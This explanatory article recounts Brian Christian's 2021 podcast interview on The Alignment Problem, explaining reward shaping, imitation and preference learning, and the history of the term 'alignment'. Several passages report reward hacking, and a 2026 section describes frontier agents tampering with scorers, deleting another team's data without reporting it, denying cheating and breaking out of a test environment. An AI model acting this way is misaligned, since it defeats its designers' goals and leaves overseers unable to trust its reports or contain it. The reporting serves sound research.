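# Brian Christian's 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours on the history told in The Alignment Problem

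## What was the 2021 interview, and how was the book behind it received?

*The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the American writer Brian Christian, is a book about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It describes how such programs came to do things their makers did not want, and what researchers have tried in response. The title is the field's name for the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want when that is hard to state exactly.

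Five months after the book was published, Christian discussed it for almost three hours with Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to work on the world's most pressing problems. The conversation came out on 5 March 2021 as episode 92 of the organisation's podcast. *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) also includes a full transcript, to which Christian added links to the research he mentioned. Christian had studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and had been a visiting scholar at Berkeley since 2012. Wiblin introduced him as "semi-technical", someone who could follow the research without working at its frontier.

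The book has three parts. *Prophecy* covers bias, fairness and transparency in systems already in use, *Agency* covers machines that learn from reward, and *Normativity* covers machines that learn from people. After some preliminaries, Wiblin started with *Agency*, and for about an hour and a half the conversation followed the book's chapters on reinforcement learning, shaping, curiosity, imitation, inference and uncertainty. He had prepared questions on *Prophecy* but dropped them for lack of time, reasoning that listeners constantly saw those topics in the news. In the less structured last hour, he asked for opinions and guesses, including ones too uncertain for the book, and Christian gave his thoughts on deception, his interviewees and how advanced AI might arrive.

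The book is less focused on the future than the interview alone would suggest. Christian deliberately put the present-day cases first. A reader who has never thought about AI safety can see what is wrong when a program that learned from the wrong data helps to put someone in jail, and can then see how the same kind of failure applies to more powerful systems. The order reflected his hunch that fairness and safety are one project.

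### What Christian set out to write

Christian committed to the book full time in the summer and autumn of 2016. By then, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had warned of long-term threats to human existence, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had warned of the harm that data-driven systems were already doing. Christian told Wiblin that each book had pulled a fire alarm. He wanted to write about what people did after the alarm, and to teach readers enough machine learning to follow that work.

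Christian interviewed about 100 people for the book. He was not very interested in interviewing those who thought advanced AI was impossible or a century away. He wanted to avoid that debate and tell a series of stories that would lead readers to the conclusion on their own, and he suspected that people who weren't worried would not read the book anyway. That is a reasonable way to write a popular history, but it makes the book weak evidence on how good the opposing case was.

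Christian sent the manuscript to his editor in October 2019, and W. W. Norton published the book on 6 October 2020. He had planned a tenth chapter, on systems that must serve several people with conflicting wishes, but he was already some 18 months late and ran out of time and space. During production he could change less and less, and once the pages were typeset, any new wording had to fill the same space as the old. As a result, the language models in the book are mostly word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Christian said that in a rewrite he would give much more room to transformer networks, the technology behind GPT-3, the OpenAI model that was attracting attention by the time of the interview.

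### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Most of the conversation assumes two ways of training a machine. Both are often used to train a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable connection strengths. AlexNet, the image recogniser that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had roughly 60 million of these, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

In supervised learning, the trainer shows the network an example, compares its answer with the right one, and slightly adjusts its connections to bring the next answer closer. After enough rounds, the network usually handles new examples too.

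In reinforcement learning, a system learns from occasional rewards rather than from correct answers, and its actions affect the situations it meets next. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a charging point at C. The reward function is the rule that assigns points to each outcome or action, such as 10 points for reaching C and minus 1 for every step. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each square. Starting from A, the policy "always go right" takes two steps and earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, while "always go left" keeps hitting the wall and loses a point per step until the run is stopped. A supervised trainer would label squares A and B with the correct move, but here the robot has to discover the moves from the points alone.

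That is easy with three squares, but with hundreds of moves before any reward, the robot can't identify which moves earned the points. One answer is temporal-difference learning, in which the system learns from changes in its own forecast without waiting for the outcome. Suppose the robot has learned that square B is worth 9 points (10 for the charger, minus 1 for the step) but estimates that A is worth only 2. When it moves from A to B, it loses 1 point and now expects 9 more. Its estimate for A should have been 8, so it can raise it immediately, before reaching C. A system can store these values and use them to choose its moves, or it can store only the moves. Christian compared storing values to having a feel for good and bad situations, and storing only moves to muscle memory.

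One of Christian's favourite stories in the history of science also involves temporal-difference learning. Neuroscientists had seen a monkey's dopamine neurons fire when it found a piece of fruit, then go quiet as it kept finding more, even though it still wanted to eat. Neither reward nor surprise fully explained the pattern. Peter Dayan and colleagues at the Salk Institute recognised it as an error in prediction, the same quantity the robot uses to correct its guess for square A. Christian granted that the biology has complications, but told Wiblin that this is still the accepted account. It underlies much of his confidence that AI research uncovers something about minds in general.

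A designer still has to work out which reward function to write. It must award points in a way that produces the intended behaviour in a system that only maximises points. Christian said every researcher has horror stories about this step.

### Who called it "alignment"?

Christian also gave Wiblin a short history of the word "alignment", part of which is accurate. He said that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, first used the word for this problem in 2014. According to Christian, Russell borrowed it from economics, where writers in the 1980s had asked how to align values within an organisation, or the incentives of two parties to a contract.

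Russell certainly used the word in public that year. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had described the fear of an AI takeover as a kind of religious mythology that damages engineering, and Russell replied on the same website, Edge, that November. His reply, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, argues that when a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, since nothing in the objective holds them back. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell wanted AI to be "provably aligned with human values" and wrote that even fairly unintelligent systems working among people would require a solution to "the value alignment problem". The phrase was associated with him by the next spring, when the interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) asked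 him what "provably aligned" means.

The economic origin is harder to confirm. Russell does not mention it in his reply. He does bring up economics in his later essay for Edge, but as one of the disciplines from which AI had picked up the bad habit of taking the goal as given from outside. Christian may have got the derivation directly from Russell, since he recalled that they discussed climate change as an alignment problem in 2014.

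Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the rival claim that their 2014 paper on corrigibility introduced the term "AI alignment problem". The claim appears in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had long worked on the problem under the name "Friendly AI".

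The published paper does not support them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an agent that lets its programmers correct it or switch it off. They used "aligned" twice, as an ordinary adjective, and never used "alignment problem". One of the two passages concerns an agent whose goal differs from the one its programmers intended. If the programmers add a penalty for deceiving them, the agent gains a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and colleagues argued that having any reason to run such a search already shows that the agent's interests are not aligned with the programmers'. The abstract in MIRI's announcement of 18 October 2014, *New paper* (2014), doesn't contain "alignment problem" either.

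An online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, gives a better account of where the term came from. One participant, who writes of MIRI as "we", recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. MIRI's drafts of a research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The finished agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, was apparently the first MIRI paper to use the term, so Yudkowsky and Soares may have confused two papers from the same year. MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that teaching a system human values was the whole job rather than one part of it.

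But another participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined* had asked Russell at an event, and Russell said he had not coined the name. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a second online discussion, mentions an older use, in a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter that had only 18 citations. "Coined" is therefore too strong. Russell seems to have brought the word into wider use in 2014, possibly without having invented it, and MIRI gave it the form that most people now use.

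### A field in its first five years

The term "alignment" was slow to catch on. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, it took off in 2018, when the researcher Rohin Shah used it in the title of a newsletter and a new discussion site was named the Alignment Forum. By 2021, "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk from AI, according to a doctoral thesis from that year quoted in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*.

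Christian watched the research community grow over the same years. He dated the change from the summer of 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He thought the paper mattered because it turned abstract worries about advanced AI into problems that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could start on, such as keeping a system reliable when the world differs from its training data. OpenAI was new, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was about to open, and the Future of Life Institute had just paid out its first research grants.

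The evidence he gave Wiblin for what followed is vivid but mostly anecdotal. At the 2016 NeurIPS conference, one of the main gatherings in machine learning, people who said they worked on safety got perplexed looks. A year later there was a day-long workshop on the subject. Around 2012 or 2013, a mentor advised Been Kim, later of Google Brain, against writing a thesis on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The mentor's reason was that trained networks do what we want, so there was no problem to solve. Kim went ahead, and the mentor eventually became an interpretability researcher. By early 2021, Christian saw safety researchers writing papers with people at technology companies and with the fairness community.

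Christian gave few numbers. He and Wiblin put MIRI's staff at 20 or 30, and he spoke of several dozen people in the world thinking about the long-term problem. Researchers had been changing jobs a good deal, most famously Amodei, who left OpenAI. Christian also worried that companies might not keep paying for safety work as they turned to making profitable products.

### Readers and reviewers

Christian thinks of himself as an ambassador from computer science to the general public, so he was surprised that computer scientists were among his keenest readers. He told Wiblin that data scientists were interested in the book too. He said even companies with no special interest in AI, such as eyeglass sellers, now had to ask whether their data were biased and what exactly their systems were optimising.

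Rohin Shah wrote the fullest early response from an alignment researcher. He already knew most of the ideas, and often who had first had them, but enjoyed learning how each person had arrived at them. He likened the book to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read. He noted, however, that the links between the historical examples in the middle part and current safety concerns are not always explicit. Newcomers presumably can't supply the missing links as a knowledgeable reader can. The reviewer Peter McCluskey was sceptical at first of the attention to present-day problems, which Christian had meant as a way into the subject.

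The general press liked the book. In the *Wall Street Journal*, David Shaywitz called it nuanced and captivating, and emphasized how often algorithms run into trouble when people apply them to real-world problems. *Kirkus Reviews* found it "technically rich but accessible", and *Publishers Weekly* praised the writing and the research. Virginia Dignum reviewed it favourably in *Nature* on 26 May 2021, alongside Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. The journalist Ezra Klein, who had Christian on his podcast that June, said he had read no better book on the main technical and moral questions of AI. In 2022 the book won an Eric and Wendy Schmidt Award for Excellence in Science Communication from the US National Academies.

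In January 2024, Stephen Marche put *The Alignment Problem* first in a *New York Times* list of the five best books about artificial intelligence. ChatGPT had been out for more than a year by then, but Christian had submitted his manuscript before GPT-3 existed, so Marche is unlikely to have been recommending the book as a guide to the chatbots people were using.

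## Why do hand-written rewards go wrong?

Christian also used a weather forecast to illustrate temporal-difference learning, the method that let the corridor robot correct its guess for square A. A forecaster might put the chance of rain on Friday at 80% on Monday, then at 60% on Tuesday. Tuesday's forecast is probably better because it uses another day's information, so the forecaster can lower Monday's estimate without waiting until Friday.

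The size of the correction depends on the prediction error, which researchers write as δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the system's estimate of the total future reward from situation s, s′ is the next situation, and r is any reward it collects in between. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then adds a small fraction of δ to V(s). In the forecast, no reward arrives between Monday and Tuesday and there is no discounting (γ = 1), so δ is 0 + 60 − 80, or minus 20 percentage points. If the fraction is a tenth, the forecast will be 78% the next time a Monday looks the same.

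The dopamine finding that Christian admired appears in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before juice, its dopamine neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. If no juice followed the light, firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, just as δ would turn negative. Surprise alone can't explain that drop, since missing juice is surprising too.

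Christian's view that the prediction-error account of dopamine is the accepted one still mostly holds, but the account has serious critics. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice. They argued that it helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its likely cause, and that several of their results conflict with the prediction-error account.

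### The bicycle that rode in circles

A system that learns this way looks for whatever earns the most points, including things its designer never thought of. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Christian gave the example of Danish researchers who were training a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. If they only gave it 100 points for arriving, it would get no feedback on its progress until it got there by luck. They therefore added points for progress towards the goal, a technique known as reward shaping. When they came back after a long weekend, the program was riding in circles as quickly as possible, because it collected points during the half of each circle when it was heading towards the goal. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called reward hacking.

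The bicycle story is real. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and then to steer to a target 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Stories like this are worth checking. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, traces a famous tale about an army's neural network that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of spotting tanks, and concludes that it probably never happened.

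Christian slightly embellished the story. The simulated bicycle moved at a constant speed, so it could not have circled "as quickly as possible". Circling was attractive partly because it was physically stable, and the program also had to keep the bicycle from falling over. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* wrongly puts the circles around the goal, when Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled its starting point. A bicycle on a circle centred on the goal would never get nearer to it and would earn nothing.

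Christian also left out that Randløv and Alstrøm solved the problem and got the bicycle to its target. About twenty years later, other researchers did the same with newer algorithms and no shaping.

### Which bonuses are safe?

Wiblin saw the flaw immediately: the bicycle gained points for approaching the goal but did not lose them for moving away. A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly which bonuses avoid the trouble. (Russell is the Stuart Russell who later popularised "alignment".) The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

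F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the bicycle rides in a loop, so that its distance from the goal goes 10, 9, 8, 9, 10. Ignoring discounting for now (γ = 1), a bonus of 1 point for each unit nearer, with no penalty for moving away, gives it 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 points per lap. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 points for progress and Christian's 100 for arriving, 110 in all. The circling bicycle exceeds that after 56 laps, with 112 points. Under the two-sided bonus, which also subtracts a point for each unit farther away, a lap gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 points, so circling earns nothing however long it lasts.

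The general proof adds up the bonuses over a whole run. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once because it comes a step later, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run goes on forever, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. If the run ends, the designer has to make that term zero by setting Φ to zero at every possible ending, including crashes. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

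With γ = 0.9, the loop gives a positive total bonus, but no more than staying still would. The four bonuses on the loop are 1.9, 1.8, −0.1 and 0, and their discounted sum is about 3.44. A bicycle that stays at distance 10 for four steps gets a bonus of 1 each time, and the discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, which is also about 3.44.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy score highest. They traced several known shaping "bugs" to bonuses of the wrong kind. In one, which they credited to David Andre and Astro Teller, a football-playing robot got points for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it as fast as it could. More than two decades later, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by describing every change to the reward that leaves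 the best policies for a given task unchanged.

The theorem covers which policy is best, but an agent may still take a very long time to find it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that how much shaping helps in practice depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the size of the main reward. Adding a constant to the potential can make the bonus more useful without changing the preferences the designer built into it.

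### "Reward states, not actions"

Christian summed up the theorem as "reward states of the environment, not actions of the agent". He gave the example of his friend Tom Griffiths's small daughter, who swept some rubbish into the bin, won praise for her sweeping, and tipped the rubbish back onto the floor to sweep it up again. Griffiths should have praised the clean floor rather than her sweeping.

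That is good advice in a kitchen, but it doesn't quite match the theorem. The safe bonus depends on the *change* from one state to the next, and the agent loses it when it undoes the change. A bonus just for being in a good state can go as wrong as the bicycle's. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for every step it spends beside its charger and 10 for plugging in, which ends the run. With little or no discounting, it scores highest by standing beside the charger indefinitely. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists real cases of this sort. A simulated robot that was supposed to pass the butter got a reward for being close to its goal, and learned to come close without arriving. A block-stacking gripper would not stack, because it would have stopped earning its reward for grasping before it started earning the reward for stacking. Christian's fuller explanation, that points for approaching need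 matching deductions for retreating, is much closer to the mathematics than his slogan.

No choice of Φ can repair a wrong main reward, because the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under that reward. In another of the essay's examples, a simulated robot arm earned points for every moment its pancake was not on the floor, and learned to hurl the pancake into the air as hard as possible. A safe shaping bonus could only have helped it learn to throw sooner. Similarly, a program playing Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game.

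Better learning methods don't solve this either. Facebook used to rank notifications by how likely a user was to respond to each one, which wore people out until they turned notifications off. According to Christian, it moved to reinforcement learning, which takes that future loss into account because the system earns no more points from a user who has turned notifications off. The system is still rewarded for engagement, but over a longer period.

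*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a mistake in the reward does more harm as the algorithm improves, and that no amount of extra data will correct it. Christian agreed with Wiblin that fixing one loophole tends to reveal another, and called this whack-a-mole. He thought Russell was generally right that people should stop designing rewards by hand. An alternative is to learn rewards from people.

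### The creatures that stayed in the trees

Reward functions can also evolve, as they did in an experiment from the early 1990s that Christian described. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that lived on a grid and could eat, hide from predators and reproduce. Each creature inherited a mixture of its parents' reward functions, with some random mutations, and learned over its life to get more of what that function rewarded.

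Creatures that had learned food was good sometimes ate everything around them and later starved. The most successful creatures had a reward function that counted food as good only if they approached it from the north or south. Direction had no bearing on whether food was good, but the rule slowed down their eating.

Other creatures inherited an attraction to trees, which sheltered them from predators, though they didn't know this. Over their lives they got better at staying near trees, until the oldest never left and starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". Evolution did not eliminate it, because by then the creatures were past the age of reproducing.

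Wiblin took this as a case of losing skills in old age, and Christian agreed. But in Christian's own account, the creatures became more skilful at pursuing the same reward as they aged. Their liking for trees protected them while they were young and clumsy, then killed them when they were older and more competent. Christian concluded that designers should look at how an agent behaves throughout its learning as well as at the end. The example also suggests that a reward can pass every test on a weak system and fail on a stronger one.

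### Rewards that come too late

Designers add bonuses because many rewards are sparse, meaning they come only after a long run of correct actions. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind encountered this problem in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They used a single design, DQN, to learn 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. Christian remembered 60 games, most of them played at superhuman level. The paper used a lower threshold, 75% of a professional tester's score, and DQN reached it on 29 games.

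DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first points in the game, the player has to climb a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump a chasm, swing on a rope, dodge an enemy and climb again to reach a key worth 100 points. DQN started by pressing buttons at random. If reaching the key took 30 correct decisions, and a random player got each one right half the time, it would succeed about once in a billion attempts. Every attempt before the first success scores zero, so DQN has nothing to learn from.

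People don't have this trouble, partly because they want to see what is in the next room. Christian said that DeepMind borrowed this idea from research on babies, who prefer to look at things they have not seen before. Marc Bellemare and colleagues turned it into a bonus in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). The exact same screen rarely appears twice, so their system estimated how often it had seen something similar. It then gave a bonus that shrank with the square root of that count, so the bonus for the hundredth sighting was about a tenth of the bonus for the first. With the bonus, the agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with 2 without it. Christian said it could now play "most of the game", which is fair only for that level.

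A novelty bonus is not a difference in potential, so the 1999 theorem does not rule out side effects. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated one in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Their agent earned a bonus for whatever it failed to predict. They placed it in a maze with a television that switched to a random picture whenever the agent changed the channel. The agent could not learn to predict random pictures, so the bonus never ran out. Christian described the agent as paralysed, glued to the screen. The published result is a little milder. The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents did learn to reach the goal when given enough time.

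Christian mentioned a remedy from Berkeley. A network is trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive frames, so it learns to ignore anything the agent can't affect. This would deal with leaves rustling in the wind, but not with this television, because the agent holds the remote control.

Curiosity, unlike a score, gives an agent a reason not to tamper with its own inputs. Christian described an imaginary basketball-playing AI that is rewarded for points. A reasonably intelligent one gets good at basketball, but a superintelligent one rewires the scoreboard to read 9,999. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied such cases in theory and found that most kinds of agent would end up deceiving themselves in a similar way. An agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to, because tampering would cut it off from anything new. Christian added that this does not make it safe,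 since it might take the solar system apart to build a bigger telescope.

### How often do current models cheat?

Developers train today's language models partly by reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. Someone had to write that program, and a model can pass its check without doing the task. Other rewards come from learned graders, which have their own problems.

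At the start of December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its researchers ran the models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

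The table below shows some of the results. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
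| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary enormously, even within one company, so current training evidently doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. But these rates apply only to these 25 scenarios, and other tests in 2026 were less comforting. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

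That same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA cites the break-in as a prominent example of reward hacking, and the incident makes Christian's example of the basketball player seem less far-fetched.

Reward hacking is difficult to measure because people and AI judges both miss cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. User reports can't show how often reward hacking happens, since nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 1,566 as overeagerness.

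How often a model cheats also depends heavily on what it has seen other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also kept cheating on new problems where they couldn't see teammates' work, at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. A model's low rate of cheating when it works alone may therefore be a poor guide to how often it cheats in a large team.

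## Can a machine learn what people want by watching and asking them?

A designer who doesn't trust a hand-written reward can instead have the machine copy a person, which is called imitation learning. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Christian gave the example of a self-steering car from the early 1990s. Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, let a neural network steer a military Hummer between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie for two hours without intervening. He set out around sunrise on a Sunday, when the roads were quiet. The network did not control the pedals or change lanes.

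Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes an earlier, slower vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van. The network, ALVINN, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and chose among 30 steering directions. It learned to predict a driver's steering from the image during about five minutes of driving at about 4 miles an hour. It could then steer the van at up to 20 miles an hour, even on stretches of road that weren't in its training. At that speed the van would have covered only 40 miles in two hours, well short of the lake, so Christian's "1990 or 1991" is probably too early for the long drive. But *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System* reports drives of over 90 miles without human intervention and speeds of up to 70 miles an hour in military vehicles, so the story itself is plausible.

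### Why small errors grow

A person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau anticipated this, so his software shifted each camera image sideways, up to seven steps each way, to show the road from the wrong position. It then calculated the steering needed to return to the centre. Wiblin described a version with extra cameras pointing left and right. Christian added that a Swiss group had put three cameras on a hiker's head to teach a drone to follow mountain trails.

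Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explained how much unfamiliar situations can increase a system's mistakes. Suppose a drive takes 100 steps, and the system makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 in situations its teacher visited. If it recovered from every mistake immediately, it would average 0.1 mistakes per drive. If its first mistake took it somewhere unfamiliar and it got every later step wrong, it would average about 5, or about 19 on a drive twice as long. In the worst case, then, mistakes grow roughly with the square of the length of the drive.

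Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The system first trains on the teacher's driving. Then it drives, and the teacher supplies the right action for every situation the system gets into. The system adds these examples to the old ones, retrains on all of them, and drives again. As long as the teacher can recover quickly from the system's mistakes, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

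Wiblin and Christian described DAgger as a way to train a real car, with the person and the computer randomly trading control, but Ross and colleagues tested it in a kart-racing video game, on a track that floats in space. With ordinary imitation, extra laps of expert driving didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. Trading control is optional, and in the simplest version the learner does all the driving after the first round.

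### From copying actions to guessing goals

A machine that imitates people perfectly also copies their faults, including any bias in their past decisions. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to spot promising Go moves from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned to predict the moves it would choose after a long search, then used those improved predictions to guide further searches. This made it better than the human players before it, but Go has rules that settle who won, and most things people want from a machine have no such rules.

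Human copying is more sophisticated than it looks. Christian described an experiment with a transparent puzzle box, in which an adult opened two latches, the first of which visibly did nothing. Chimpanzees skipped the useless latch. Three-year-olds copied both steps, and five-year-olds did so even more. The children could say which step was silly, but they seem to have assumed that an adult who did it on purpose had a reason. They left out the extra step when something else explained it, such as an injury.

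In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes some behaviour and works out which reward function that behaviour would maximise. It can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to pursue the same reward, perhaps more skilfully. Christian argued for this approach on the grounds that goals are often simpler than actions. A driver wants to avoid hitting things, make progress, and keep right except to pass, but a list of the correct steering for every arrangement of traffic would be endless.

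Christian cited an early study by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng at Stanford, who used a simple driving simulator. Their 2004 method assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as collisions and seconds spent in each lane. The program looks for weights under which the human driver outscores every policy it has found so far. It then trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats this until its feature totals are close to the driver's. Suppose the program and the driver both average no collisions and 50 seconds a minute in the right-hand lane. If those are the only features, both earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The program can therefore do as well as the driver without learning the driver's actual weights.

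Christian said that by the late 2000s, a Stanford helicopter was performing stunts learned from a human pilot. Its program inferred from the pilot's attempts what the pilot was trying to do, and could then do it better than the pilot.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Matching someone's behaviour may be enough in the conditions where the system observed it. In other conditions the system needs to know the goal, and behaviour rarely reveals it. The corridor robot that always goes right might be earning points for reaching the charger at C, or for moving right. If someone moves the charger to A, the robot should go left under the first reward but keep going right under the second. Safe shaping bonuses add many more candidates, since they don't change the best policy that an observer sees. Even a reward of zero for everything fits the robot's behaviour, because then no behaviour is better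 than any other.

People also act against their own wishes. A system designed on the assumption that they don't will infer that an alcoholic wants alcohol. Christian knew someone with an alcohol addiction who found that a social media app had detected them staring at images of alcohol. Someone who wants to drink and someone who is trying and failing to stop can leave the same record of clicks and pauses, and more of the same data will not distinguish them. Knowing that one of them had poured away all the alcohol in the house would help, because it shows what that person wants on reflection.

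Christian thought that formal models of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes were still rudimentary. In his book, he suggests that people should be able to inspect the values a system has attributed to them and correct any mistakes. That seems a sensible safeguard, at least where the system can display those values in a form people understand.

### Nine hundred comparisons and a backflip

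Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. For example, few people could make a simulated robot do a backflip by controlling each of its joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people two clips of the robot at a time, each one or two seconds long, and asked them to pick the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the robot trained to maximise that reward. People then compared clips of the robot's new attempts.

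The method needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If the network gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, as in chess ratings, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The correction to the network is small if the person picks the first clip and larger if they pick the second, which had a predicted chance of 27%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

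After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright. Christian found this very encouraging, partly because the researchers had told him they had not expected it to work. They had made the comparisons themselves, so the backflip alone doesn't show that strangers could teach the robot. The other experiments are better evidence of that. Hired contractors gave most of the feedback on eight standard simulated robotics tasks, and training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In *Q\*bert*, an agent trained on 5,500 human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

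Agents can exploit a learned reward too. In one set of tests, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of a person. When it gave feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

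Wiblin introduced this paper as work on inverse reinforcement learning, and Christian called it "something like" that. Both methods try to infer a hidden reward function, but preference learning uses people's choices instead of their own performance, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains. So someone who can't do a backflip can still teach one. Some of the earlier difficulties remain. Adding a point to every step of two equally long clips doesn't change the predicted choice between them, so people's choices can't reveal whether those points belong in the reward. People also often make systematic errors, and *B-Pref* (2021), which uses the same formula, warns that ignoring these errors can lead to poor inferences about what people prefer.

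### From backflips to chatbots

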